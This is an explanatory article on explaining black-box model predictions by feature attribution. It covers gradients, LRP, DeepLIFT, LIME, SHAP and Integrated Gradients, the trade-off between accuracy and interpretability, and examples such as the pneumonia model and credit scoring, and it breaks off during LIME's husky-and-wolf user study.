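# Explaining black-box predictions by feature importance: SHAP and Integrated Gradients

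## What makes a predictive model a black box

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining the individual outputs of a predictive model. A predictive model is a formula or program that takes facts about a case and returns an estimate of something unknown, such as the chance that a borrower will default or the kind of animal in a photograph. Each input fact, such as an income, a pixel or a word, is called a feature. A feature attribution is a list of numbers giving each feature's share of a single prediction. Two of the best-known methods, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and Integrated Gradients, date from 2017. SHAP applies a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. Integrated Gradients adds up a model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a neutral input to the real one.

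People use these methods when a model is a black box, meaning that they can compute its outputs but cannot understand why it produces them. Engineers rarely write the rules of a modern model by hand. They choose a general form with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training procedure sets those numbers so that the outputs fit a large set of past cases. The usual procedure does not favor models that people can understand.

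Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that people want reasons even for good predictions because the usual tests score a model only on its predictions, while those who deploy it care about things the score doesn't measure. He cites a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma than for others. In the hospital records they did die less often, because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, these patients would have lost the treatment that kept them alive, and no accuracy score on the old records would have exposed the fault.

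Debugging of this kind is one common reason to want an explanation. A person whose loan application fails may also want one, to contest the decision or do better next time. Trust is a vaguer reason. Lipton points out that if trust means only confidence that the model predicts well, accuracy figures provide it and an explanation adds nothing. Scientists also look inside models for clues about the world. But according to the documentation for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, an interpretation of a model may not carry over to the process that produced the data.

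### Reading a linear model

Some models need little explaining. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, its coefficient, and adds up the results:

y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

The coefficient β₁ is the change in the prediction when x₁ rises by one unit and every other feature stays the same. For a yes/no feature, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, β₁ is the change in the prediction when the value switches from no to yes. The constant β₀ is the prediction when every feature is zero.

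The gradient generalizes this idea. A model's gradient is the list of its slopes, one per feature, and each slope measures how fast the output changes as that feature alone moves by a very small amount. In a linear model, the gradient is the list of coefficients and is the same for every case, so a reader who knows the coefficients can account for any prediction the model makes.

Even so, interpreting coefficients takes some care. The textbook chapter *Interpreting Regressors* imagines a model that rates hurdlers by height and weight. A positive coefficient for height would mean that taller people hurdle better than shorter people of the same weight, who are less thin, not that taller people hurdle better on average. Coefficients also depend on units, so comparing the coefficient of a feature measured in miles with that of one measured in volts doesn't show which matters more. They also depend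 on which other features the model includes. Lipton notes that the coefficient linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

In March 2026 SCHUFA, the German credit bureau, introduced a credit score for millions of people that adds up points from twelve criteria. According to mobiFlip's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*, a mortgage adds 55 points, a completed identity check 38, an address held for twenty years or more up to 94, and a record free of payment defaults up to 264. The twelve maxima add up to 999, the highest possible score. Some criteria are not linear. A customer loses no points for one enquiry from outside the banking sector in the past year, but loses all 99 points for that criterion if there are more than three. She can still look up the points for each criterion in a small table, add them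 on paper, and see exactly which criteria account for a neighbour's higher score.

### Secret models and complicated models

The old SCHUFA score was a black box to the people it rated. Deutsche Wirtschafts-Nachrichten's *Neuer Schufa-Score* reports that the score used about 250 data items, and describes its reform as partly a response to European Court of Justice rulings in 2023 and 2025 that called for more transparency in scoring.

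Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any human to understand or if its owner keeps it proprietary. Some models are both. One of her examples of a proprietary model is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. Rudin believes, on the evidence available to her, that its formula is not complicated, but outsiders cannot inspect it and may not even be able to run it on their own cases. If a model is complicated but public, analysts at least know which features it uses and what form it takes. Secrecy can also encourage complexity, since a very simple secret formula would be easy to reconstruct from its outputs. A company that sells predictions therefore has a motive to make its model more elaborate.

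Publishing a model ends the secrecy about that model, but not necessarily about others its owner uses. On 30 September 2026, ntv's *Bericht* (2026) relayed findings that SCHUFA still uses scores that consumers cannot see. Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026) reported the same day that firms can obtain additional creditworthiness data on request, and that SCHUFA denies lacking transparency. Lenders may therefore get more information about a borrower from SCHUFA than the published points table provides.

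A model can also be a black box because it is too complex to understand, and publishing it doesn't solve that problem. If a company posted every parameter of a large neural network online, its customers still wouldn't understand its predictions. Feature attribution addresses this second problem, but it requires access to the model. An analyst has to run the model and, for Integrated Gradients, also obtain its gradients. Outsiders often can't do either with a secret model.

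### Why trees and neural networks resist reading

Under Lipton's strictest test, which he calls simulatability, a model is too complicated if a person could not take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses this criterion and limits the depth of its standard decision trees to meet it. A model's size matters as much as its type. A linear model with ten thousand features fails the test, so Lipton denies that linear models or decision trees are inherently readable.

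A decision tree is a branching series of yes/no tests with a number at the end of each branch. A small tree is easy to follow. Boosting combines many small trees into a large model. It fits the first tree to the data and each later tree to the errors that remain, then adds up all the outputs. Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, give the example of a model of 2,000 boosted trees that predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. If each tree were only three tests deep, the model would contain up to 14,000 tests, and a single person's prediction would use 6,000 of them.

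Summarising each feature with one weight, as in a linear model, is difficult partly because a black-box model's response to a feature is usually nonlinear. An extra $10,000 of income makes a great difference to someone who cannot pay the rent and hardly any to a billionaire, so the slope depends on the starting income. In a tree model, the output stays flat until a feature crosses a threshold, then jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and useless as a summary.

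Nonlinearity alone makes a model only somewhat harder to understand, because one can plot the curve for each feature. Generalized additive models, for example, consist only of one-feature curves added together. According to *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018), they keep much of the readability of linear models because they leave out interactions between features.

An interaction is a part of the prediction that depends on features jointly and belongs to none of them alone. Suppose a model contains the product of two features as well as the features themselves:

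y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₁x₂

Raising x₁ by one unit now changes the prediction by β₁ + β₃x₂. The coefficient β₁ therefore describes the effect of x₁ only when x₂ is zero, which *Interpreting Regressors* calls easy to overlook. The chapter fits such a model to penguin measurements. Each extra millimetre of flipper length goes with an extra 0.13 mm of bill length in Adélie penguins and 0.22 mm in chinstraps, so the relationship between the two lengths depends on the species. A reader can cope with one interaction, but thirty features form 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, and boosted trees and neural networks can use any of them with no explicit list of which ones they use.

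Neural networks are also hard to interpret because training fills them with intermediate features that no engineer chose or named. A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a nonlinear function (commonly one that replaces negative values with zero) and passes the result to the next layer. As the layers combine the original features, those features lose their individual meaning. In a photo classifier, a reader learns nothing from the weight on a single pixel, since that pixel shows fur in one picture and sky in the next. Lipton's milder test of readability, decomposability, requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation, and a deep network fails it at nearly every unit.

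### A loan model with one interaction

An invented example small enough to check by hand shows what an interaction does to an explanation. A bank estimates an applicant's risk of default from three yes/no features. Let a = 1 if the applicant has missed a payment, b = 1 if she has high debt, and c = 1 if she has moved house recently; each is 0 otherwise. The model is:

default risk in percent = 10 + 20a + 10b + 30ab

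The recent move, c, does not appear in the formula and has no effect on the result.

| Missed payment (a) | High debt (b) | Default risk |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 10% |
| no | yes | 20% |
| yes | no | 30% |
| yes | yes | 70% |

A missed payment raises the risk by 20 points (from 10 to 30) for an applicant with low debt and by 50 points (from 20 to 70) for one with high debt, so no single weight describes the feature's effect. An average of the two figures would be wrong for every applicant, and the coefficient of 20 in the formula is right only for those with low debt.

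This model is not a black box, because its whole behaviour fits in four rows. A decision tree with two levels of tests would reproduce it, and so would a neural network with one intermediate unit that computes max(0, a + b − 1), which equals 1 when both problems are present and 0 otherwise. It is easy to see that this unit stands for "missed payment and high debt together", but in a network with millions of units, nobody labels what each one stands for.

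For a model this small, the complete table is a global explanation, an account of the model's behaviour over every case it may be given. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, write that "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". A model with 2,000 trees is too complex to explain this way. A linear model has one set of coefficients that holds for every case, but a complex model has no such summary. Their 2016 paper suggests describing the complex model's behaviour around one particular case instead, which is much easier. Such a description is a local explanation.

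A local explanation may not hold for other inputs, even similar ones. Lipton warns that changing one pixel of a photograph may greatly change its saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels to which a classifier's output is most sensitive. Still, many local explanations viewed together can reveal a wider pattern. When Lundberg and Lee stacked the explanations for their census model, marital status emerged as the most powerful predictor of income, which led them to suspect that many respondents had reported a couple's joint income rather than their own.

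### The attribution problem

An applicant with a = b = c = 1 has missed a payment, carries high debt and has recently moved. The model puts her risk at 70 percent, compared with 10 percent for an applicant with none of these features. How should the 60-percentage-point difference be divided among a, b and c?

Zero seems the obvious share for the recent move, since changing c never changes the output, though even this depends on how a method treats features that tend to occur together. The missed payment alone adds 20 points, and the debt alone adds 10. The remaining 30 points appear only when both are present.

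One could start with the applicant with no problems and add hers one at a time. If the missed payment is added first, it accounts for 20 points and the debt for 40. If the debt is added first, it accounts for 10 and the missed payment for 50. Both divisions add up to 60, and the formula provides no reason to prefer either order.

The gradient does not settle how to divide the 60 points between a and b. If we let a and b take values between 0 and 1, the slope for a is 20 + 30b and the slope for b is 10 + 30a. At the applicant's position, where a and b are both 1, the slopes are 50 and 40, which add up to 90, well over the 60 points to be divided. At the starting point, where both are 0, the slopes are 20 and 10, which leaves half of the 60 points unexplained.

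We choose the starting point, called the baseline, which is the reference input against which a method explains a prediction. If we compare the applicant with someone who also has high debt but has never missed a payment, the gap to explain shrinks from 60 points to 50, and the missed payment accounts for all 50. Using a linear model's coefficients as explanations also implies a baseline, a case in which every numerical feature is zero, such as a house with no floor area. Molnar, in *Do Linear Models Create Good Explanations?*, objects that such a case is usually artificial and unlikely to occur in reality.

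Once an analyst has fixed the baseline, the task is to find three numbers that satisfy

70 = 10 + φₐ + φ_b + φ_c

where φ (phi) stands for a feature's share. The requirement that the shares add up to the prediction minus the baseline prediction is called completeness, and it is only one equation for three unknowns. Infinitely many divisions satisfy it, including absurd ones that assign all 60 points to the recent move. Any attribution method has to bring in further conditions to pick one of them; SHAP, for instance, averages over every order in which the features could arrive.

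## How much accuracy a readable model gives up

If a readable model predicted as well as a black box, there would be little reason to build the black box and then divide its predictions among the input features. Many practitioners think the most accurate models have to be unreadable, and *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) is the classic statement of this view. Breiman wrote that most of his fellow statisticians assumed their data came from a random process of a known type, such as a linear formula plus noise, while others treated the process as unknown and looked for any algorithm that predicted well. He sided with the second group and thought the usual approach had led to irrelevant theory and questionable conclusions.

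He also accepted that better predictions meant giving up simplicity. But he seems to have been thinking mainly of linear models and single decision trees as the simple models. A random forest, which averages the outputs of many trees, usually predicts better than either. Researchers have since built readable models that are far more flexible, so we need to measure again how much accuracy they give up.

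### The pneumonia models

Researchers faced this choice in the mid-1990s when they set out to predict which pneumonia patients would die. They compared neural networks with logistic regression, a linear model that passes its total through an S-shaped function to give a probability. In course slides on the case, Verma and Gill report an AUC of 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

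The researchers chose logistic regression anyway. A third model, made of readable rules, had revealed the asthma problem described earlier. Caruana (2017) argues in lecture slides that the neural network had probably learned the same pattern, and that removing it would not have been enough because the network might contain other harmful patterns that the rules had not revealed. For instance, pregnant women may get aggressive treatment and so look safer than they are. In the logistic regression, the researchers could correct the asthma problem by changing one negative coefficient to positive or zero.

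The network's score of 0.86 is less impressive than it looks, because reproducing the dangerous asthma pattern raised a model's score on the old records.

Two decades later, Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the problem with a generalized additive model that also had room for pairs of features:

score = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fᵢ is a curve that a doctor can see on a plot. Each fᵢⱼ covers one pair of features and can be shown as a heat map. The algorithm keeps only the pairs that seem most useful. For a yes/no outcome, the score passes through the same S-shaped function as in logistic regression.

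The plots showed that a history of chest pain or heart disease, like asthma, lowered the predicted risk, according to the talk abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. The 1990s network had probably contained these patterns too, but nobody knew, because the rule-based model had no rules about them. An editor can redraw one curve in an additive model without changing the others.

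Caruana and colleagues also built a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using hundreds of thousands of records with thousands of attributes. They report accuracy comparable to that of the best unreadable methods. If additive models do match neural networks on medical data, much of the gap between 0.77 and 0.86 arose because logistic regression fits only straight-line effects, and making a model readable lowers accuracy only a little.

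### Additive models and black boxes on tables

The loan model from the first section shows where an additive model can still lose accuracy. Suppose that the four combinations of missed payment and high debt are equally common. The formula without an interaction that comes closest to the true risks, by squared error, is

2.5 + 35a + 25b

The additive model predicts risks of 2.5, 27.5, 37.5 and 62.5 percent where the true risks are 10, 20, 30 and 70, an error of 7.5 points for every applicant. Adding one pairwise term removes the error, but a pairwise model would have the same kind of error if the risk depended on three features jointly. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes additive models as weaker where interactions among many features dominate, but competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially small datasets. Tabular data has one row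 per case and one column per feature, as in bank or hospital records.

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on twenty tabular datasets, tuning the settings of each model over 68,500 runs in total. The alternatives included random forests, boosted trees and neural networks, as well as plain linear models and decision trees. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and readability on such data. This means black-box models are not always more accurate, but they may still be more accurate on average, and twenty datasets is a small sample.

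A larger comparison does show a gap in accuracy. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets, kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks, and ran 16 kinds of model on them. The additive model was the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which builds its curves and pairwise terms by boosting small trees. The others included LightGBM and CatBoost, two popular programs for boosted trees, and RealMLP, a neural network. The researchers rated the models with the Elo system from chess, where a lead of d points means an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). A model wins when it has a lower error than another on the same data.

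| Model | Readable in principle | Elo, 2025 | Shortfall from the best, 2025 | Elo, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | no | not yet released | not yet released | 1,866 |
| RealMLP | no | 1,569 | 6.4% | 1,474 |
| LightGBM | no | 1,532 | 8.3% | 1,404 |
| CatBoost | no | 1,489 | 7.6% | 1,394 |
| EBM | yes | 1,292 | 14.4% | not listed |
| Linear model | yes | 919 | 30.6% | not listed |

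The figures show each model after tuning and averaging several tuned versions, except for TabPFN-3.5, which runs with its default settings. In 2025 LightGBM led EBM by 240 points, so it would be expected to win about 80 percent of their contests. EBM would be expected to beat a linear model about 90 percent of the time. A readable model that can fit curves and combine pairs of features therefore closes most of the gap between a linear model and a black box.

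Elo counts wins but not their size. The shortfall column shows how much lower the best model's error is on each dataset, as a percentage of the given model's error, averaged over all datasets. For yes/no outcomes, the error is 1 minus the AUC. If EBM has an AUC of 0.85 on some dataset, its error is 0.15, and an error 14.4 percent lower would mean an AUC of about 0.87. No model is best on every dataset, so even RealMLP, at the top of the 2025 table, has a shortfall.

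The newest black boxes have moved further ahead. TabPFN-3.5 is a large neural network that Prior Labs trained in advance on artificial tables. Given a table of past cases and some new ones, it predicts outcomes for the new ones without a separate training run. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), Prior Labs' own technical report, puts it 462 Elo points ahead of LightGBM on the same 51 datasets, for an expected win rate of about 93 percent. Elo ratings depend on which models are compared, so the table's two Elo columns are not comparable. But LightGBM's shortfall rose from 8.3 to 16.4 percent in a little over a year because the best model on each dataset had become much better. EBM's shortfall must have grown too, unless EBM itself has improved.

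These results come from random splits, in which the test cases resemble the training cases. But a bank trains its model on past borrowers and applies it to future ones. When Prior Labs tested on later periods or on groups absent from the training data, tuned conventional neural networks kept a small lead over TabPFN-3.5, though Prior Labs attributes part of that lead to the size of those datasets.

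Readable models may do relatively well on data unlike their training data. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) built an additive model from smooth curves and pairwise terms. On 300 ordinary tabular datasets, it ranked in the top third of more than 30 models. They then took 40 datasets with numerical outcomes and used an adversarial search to choose a connected region in the middle of each that was hard to predict. They trained on the rest of the data and tested on that region. Their model lost less accuracy than LightGBM did (p = 0.006), probably because a smooth curve continues sensibly across a gap. They were testing their own model on artificial gaps, so the result is weak evidence of how a credit model would age. It still suggests that rankings on random splits overstate what a bank would gain from a black box.

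### Images and text

Additive models suit tables because a column means the same thing in every row. A curve or weight for "missed a payment", for example, is worth reading because it describes the same fact about every applicant. A pixel's meaning changes from image to image. If a cat moves a little to the left, nearly every pixel changes but the right answer is still "cat", so an accurate classifier has to respond to arrangements of many pixels.

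Adding pairwise terms doesn't make an additive model accurate enough for images. A small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, which form about 11.3 billion pairs, and no single pair is enough to show something like an ear. The problem is milder for text because words have meanings, but a model that adds up a score for each word gives "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same total. For such data, a readable model built directly on the raw inputs would lose so much accuracy that few people would consider it. One can instead try to make a network's intermediate features meaningful, but that is a different task from fitting readable curves to a table.

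### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, and she wants developers to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions such as bail or medical treatment. She argues that an explanation that matched a black box on every input would be the same function and could replace it, so any simpler explanation must differ from the model somewhere. If a simple stand-in agrees with the model in 90 percent of cases, it misdescribes the other 10 percent, and an applicant cannot tell whether her case is one of them. An interpretable model avoids this problem because its explanation is, as *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* puts it, an exact representation of the model's logic.

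This argument applies most directly to explanations meant to reproduce the model's behaviour. A feature attribution has a more limited purpose. If it divides the loan applicant's 60 points by adding her missed payment first and her debt second, the shares of 20 for the missed payment and 40 for the debt are correct for that order. But they leave out the interaction, and a reader who takes 20 points as the general effect of a missed payment will be wrong about other applicants.

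The other part of Rudin's argument is about how many good models there are. Breiman noticed that very different models often fit the same data almost equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Even for a simple linear formula, there are 142,506 ways to pick five features out of thirty, and several of them may well give almost the same accuracy.

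The loan example can show the effect exactly. Suppose that every past borrower with high debt had also missed a payment. The bank's records then contain no one with high debt alone, and the formula

10 + 20a + 40b

gives the right risk for everyone in them: 10, 30 or 70 percent. So does the original formula with its interaction. No test on these records can favour either, and the new formula is easier to read.

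Rudin argues that when many models perform about equally well, a simple one may be among them, so developers should look for it before settling for a black box. Her example is a list of three rules that uses only age, sex and the number of past offences, yet predicts re-arrest about as accurately as the commercial tool COMPAS. This is strong evidence for one kind of data, but her general argument shows only that a simple, accurate model is likely to exist. All the good models could be complicated, and the only way to find out is to search. The search also takes time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared nine readable methods on 137 datasets with numerical outcomes and seven on 79 with yes/no outcomes, and methods that optimise for a small, sparse structure took significantly longer to train. EBM and symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula, did best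 on numerical outcomes. No method consistently led on yes/no outcomes, so a developer may have to try several.

The Rashomon effect also means that readability doesn't make a model right. For an applicant who has high debt but has never missed a payment, the two loan formulas give 50 percent and 20 percent. The bank's records cannot show which is correct, and a loan officer who reads the simpler formula learns only what that formula does. (For the same reason, retraining a black box can change its attributions even when its accuracy stays the same.)

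### Where a black box still needs explaining

Rudin denies only that a trade-off is necessary, so the average gap in TabArena does not refute her. Still, a developer who insists on a readable model should expect to lose some accuracy on many tables and a great deal on photographs. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how much harm the errors would do. An advertiser who ranks customers slightly better may never need to know why. A hospital might reasonably give up two points of AUC for the chance to find another rule like the asthma one before it harms someone.

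Readable models also stop being readable as they grow. The additive model that Dimitriadis and colleagues tested has a term for every pair of features, so thirty features would give it 30 curves and 435 surfaces, more than anyone would study. The hospital readmission model has thousands of attributes, so it is easier to use for one patient at a time. A doctor can list the terms that raised or lowered that patient's score and look at the largest. Such a list is already a feature attribution, and it is unusually exact because the model computes the score by adding up the terms. A developer who chooses a very large additive model may therefore end up reading it much as others read an explained black box.

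The advice to use an interpretable model is also meant for people who can choose the model. A regulator examining a lender, or an expert witness in a dispute over a refused loan, usually can't. An auditor with access to the data might train a simpler model and show that the lender could have managed without a black box, but that would not show why the lender's own model rejected a particular applicant. To answer that, the auditor has to explain the model that made the decision.

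## The first methods for explaining single predictions

Most early measures of importance ranked features for the whole model, which is little help to an auditor who has to explain one decision. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) objected that a feature can matter a great deal in one region of the data and not at all in another. Decision trees were the only classifiers they knew of that provided explanations for individual predictions, and they proposed a way to explain the predictions of other classifiers.

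### Gradients as explanations

"How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions" (2010) explains a prediction by the gradient of the model's estimated probability at that case. The paper tests this on a model that predicts whether a chemical compound causes mutations in DNA, using counts of 142 molecular substructures. It computes the gradient for each of 4,512 test compounds and ranks the substructures by their average gradient. Of ten substructures known to be toxic, nine came near the top. Five known to have a detoxifying effect had an average rank of 138 out of 142. The individual gradients also revealed an exception that the ranking alone would have hidden. Epoxides, one of the toxic groups, raised the predicted risk for most compounds that contained them but not for steroids, and toxicologists had reported in 1983 that epoxides don't make steroids toxic.

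Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the same idea to photographs. In a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A neural network is approximately linear very close to any given image, with weights given by the gradient, the slopes of the output with respect to each pixel. They computed these slopes for a class score, such as the score for "dog", dropped the signs, and displayed the result as a saliency map. Computing a map takes one run of backpropagation, the procedure used in training to compute all of a network's slopes in a single sweep from the output back to the input. They also used the maps as a starting point for locating objects in a public competition, with an error rate of 46.4 percent. The winner had an error rate of 29.9 percent but, unlike them, had trained on the locations of objects.

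A slope is a rate of change, though, not a share of the prediction. Multiplying it by the feature's value, as people do with the coefficients of a linear model, turns it into something like a share. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) found that this product, gradient times input, gave much clearer pictures than the gradient alone. The product estimates how far the output would fall if the feature dropped to zero, so its implicit baseline is zero. The estimate is exact for a linear model. For the loan applicant, whose missed payment and high debt both have the value 1, the products equal the slopes, which add up to more than the 60 points to be divided.

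### Saturation

Gradients can also miss a feature altogether. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the paper that introduced Integrated Gradients, give an example with one feature:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The formula 1 − ReLU(1 − x) gives 1 − ReLU(1) = 0 at x = 0 and 1 − ReLU(−1) = 1 at x = 2. The output rises with a slope of 1 until x reaches 1 and then stays flat, so the gradient and gradient times input are both zero at x = 2. Both methods therefore assign x zero importance there, even though x is the only feature that could have raised the output from 0 to 1.

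Researchers call this saturation. A model's probability flattens out as it approaches 0 or 1, so gradients are least informative for the most confident predictions. Baehrens and his coauthors had described the problem themselves. At the centre of a cluster of similar cases, where the probability peaks, their method gives every feature a score of zero. They suggested using second derivatives there, which show that a feature matters but not in which direction. Second derivatives are also zero where the probability is completely flat.

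A natural remedy is to take a bigger step. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered parts of a photograph and measured how the classifier's output changed. In the example above, moving x from 2 to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so x gets full credit. But covering one feature at a time fails when either of two features is enough to produce the same output. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe a network whose output is x₁ + x₂, capped at 1. If both features equal 1, removing either leaves the output at 1, so neither seems to matter. Covering is also slow, since every patch requires another run of the network.

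Gradients have the opposite problem at thresholds. For example, ReLU(x − 10) is zero until x passes 10. As x rises from 9.99 to 10.01, gradient times input jumps from 0 to 10.01, although the output rises by only 0.01.

### Layer-wise Relevance Propagation and DeepLIFT

Two methods kept the speed of the backward sweep but passed something other than slopes. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the output score and distribute it, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. If unit i has activation aᵢ and feeds unit j through a weight wᵢⱼ, it contributes zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ to j's total. The basic rule divides j's relevance Rⱼ in proportion to these contributions:

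Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

For example, if a unit with a relevance of 6 received 2 from one input and 1 from another, it passes back 4 to the first and 2 to the second. The relevances in each layer are meant to add up to the prediction score. *What is relevant in a text document?* calls this the conservation principle.

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) can be equivalent to a gradient method, though it looks quite different. In 2016 Shrikumar and her coauthors proved that in a network of ReLUs the basic rule gives exactly gradient times input, as long as the sum in the denominator includes the unit's bias, the constant it adds to its inputs. The rule then has the same problem with saturation. In the one-feature example at x = 2, the ReLU's activation is 0, so it contributes nothing to the output, and the entire score of 1 goes to the constant. Later versions of LRP use other rules in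 some layers, to which the proof doesn't apply.

DeepLIFT, which the same group introduced in 2016 and revised in 2017, compares the network's run on the actual input with its run on a reference input, or baseline, that the analyst chooses. It records how much every unit changes between the two runs and divides the change in the output among the inputs. For each connection, it computes a multiplier, which is the connection's contribution divided by the change in its input. For a weighted sum, the multiplier is the weight. For a ReLU, the Rescale rule divides the change in output by the change in input. To get a feature's multiplier, DeepLIFT multiplies these together along each route from the feature to the output and adds up the results.

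With a reference of x = 0, the saturation example works out as follows:

| Quantity | At x = 0 | At x = 2 | Change | Multiplier for this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − x | 1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| f(x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The product of the multipliers is 0.5 and the feature changed by 2, so its contribution is 1, which is the whole rise in the output. The threshold problem also disappears, because the contribution of x to ReLU(x − 10) at x = 10.01 is now 0.01.

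In the loan model, we can compute the interaction with a single ReLU of a + b − 1. When a and b both go from 0 to 1, the ReLU's input rises by 2 and its output by 1. The multiplier is therefore 0.5, and each feature gets half of the 30 shared points. In total, the missed payment gets 35 points and the debt gets 25, which add up to 60.

The Rescale rule doesn't always share credit so evenly. If a network computes the smaller of two features by subtraction, as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the rule gives all the credit to whichever is smaller. Shrikumar and her coauthors considered this misleading, since both features have to be high for the output to be high. Their second rule, RevealCancel, gives each feature half the credit. It separates a unit's positive inputs from its negative ones and averages the effect each group has when added first and when added second.

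### Different explanations for the same function

DeepLIFT divides credit at every unit, so its answer can depend on how the network arranges its arithmetic. Sundararajan and his coauthors show this with two small networks:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The functions f and g give the same output for every input and differ only in where they subtract the 1. They output 1 at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, and 0 at the reference, where both features are zero. Yet the Rescale rule gives x₁ and x₂ contributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for f, and 2 and −1 for g.

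In f, the final unit subtracts the 1. Its input must rise from −1 to 0 before the output changes, so half of its total rise of 2 has no effect, and the rule halves the contributions of both features. In g, the first unit subtracts the 1 from x₁ alone, so the threshold reduces only x₁'s contribution. LRP gives the same results if the denominator leaves out the biases. If the denominator includes them, LRP gives 3 and −1 for both networks, as gradient times input does. These add up to 2, but the output is 1, and LRP assigns the remaining −1 to a constant.

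Sundararajan and colleagues argue that if two networks, f and g, give the same output for every input, their attributions should also be the same, a requirement they call implementation invariance. Training might produce either network, and an explanation of a borrower's score would be of no use to the borrower if it changed when the bank switched from f to g. An engineer studying the units inside a network might care about the difference, but attributions to the input features are a poor way to describe it. Plain gradients satisfy the requirement because a function's slope doesn't depend on how the network computes the function. By 2017, the familiar methods either missed features whose effect had saturated or could depend on the network's wiring. Integrated Gradients avoids both problems by adding up plain gradients between the baseline and the input.

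### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presented a different method, Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME), which does not use the model's internals. LIME fits a small, readable model to the black box's behaviour near one case.

For a photograph, LIME first divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It makes thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out, and runs the black box on every copy. It then gives each copy a weight according to its closeness to the original:

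weight = exp(−D² / σ²)

Here D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Finally, LIME fits a linear model that predicts the black box's output from which patches are visible. Copies with larger weights count for more in the fit, and the linear model is limited to a few patches, perhaps ten. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. For text, LIME removes words instead of patches.

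LIME needs only a model's outputs, so it works on any model that an analyst can run. It took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a random forest with 1,000 trees, and about ten minutes to explain one from a large image network. Ribeiro and his coauthors point out that the choice of patches limits what LIME's explanations can express. For example, no list of patches can explain why a model labels every sepia photograph "retro".

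### The husky and the wolf

"Why Should I Trust You?" describes a test of whether such explanations help people notice a bad model. The test used a deliberately flawed classifier, trained to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

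They showed ten of the classifier's predictions to graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were correct, but the classifier had labeled a wolf without snow as a husky and a husky in snow as a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations of the same ten predictions.

| Out of 27 students | Before explanations | After explanations |
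|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 | 3 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible cue | 12 | 25 |

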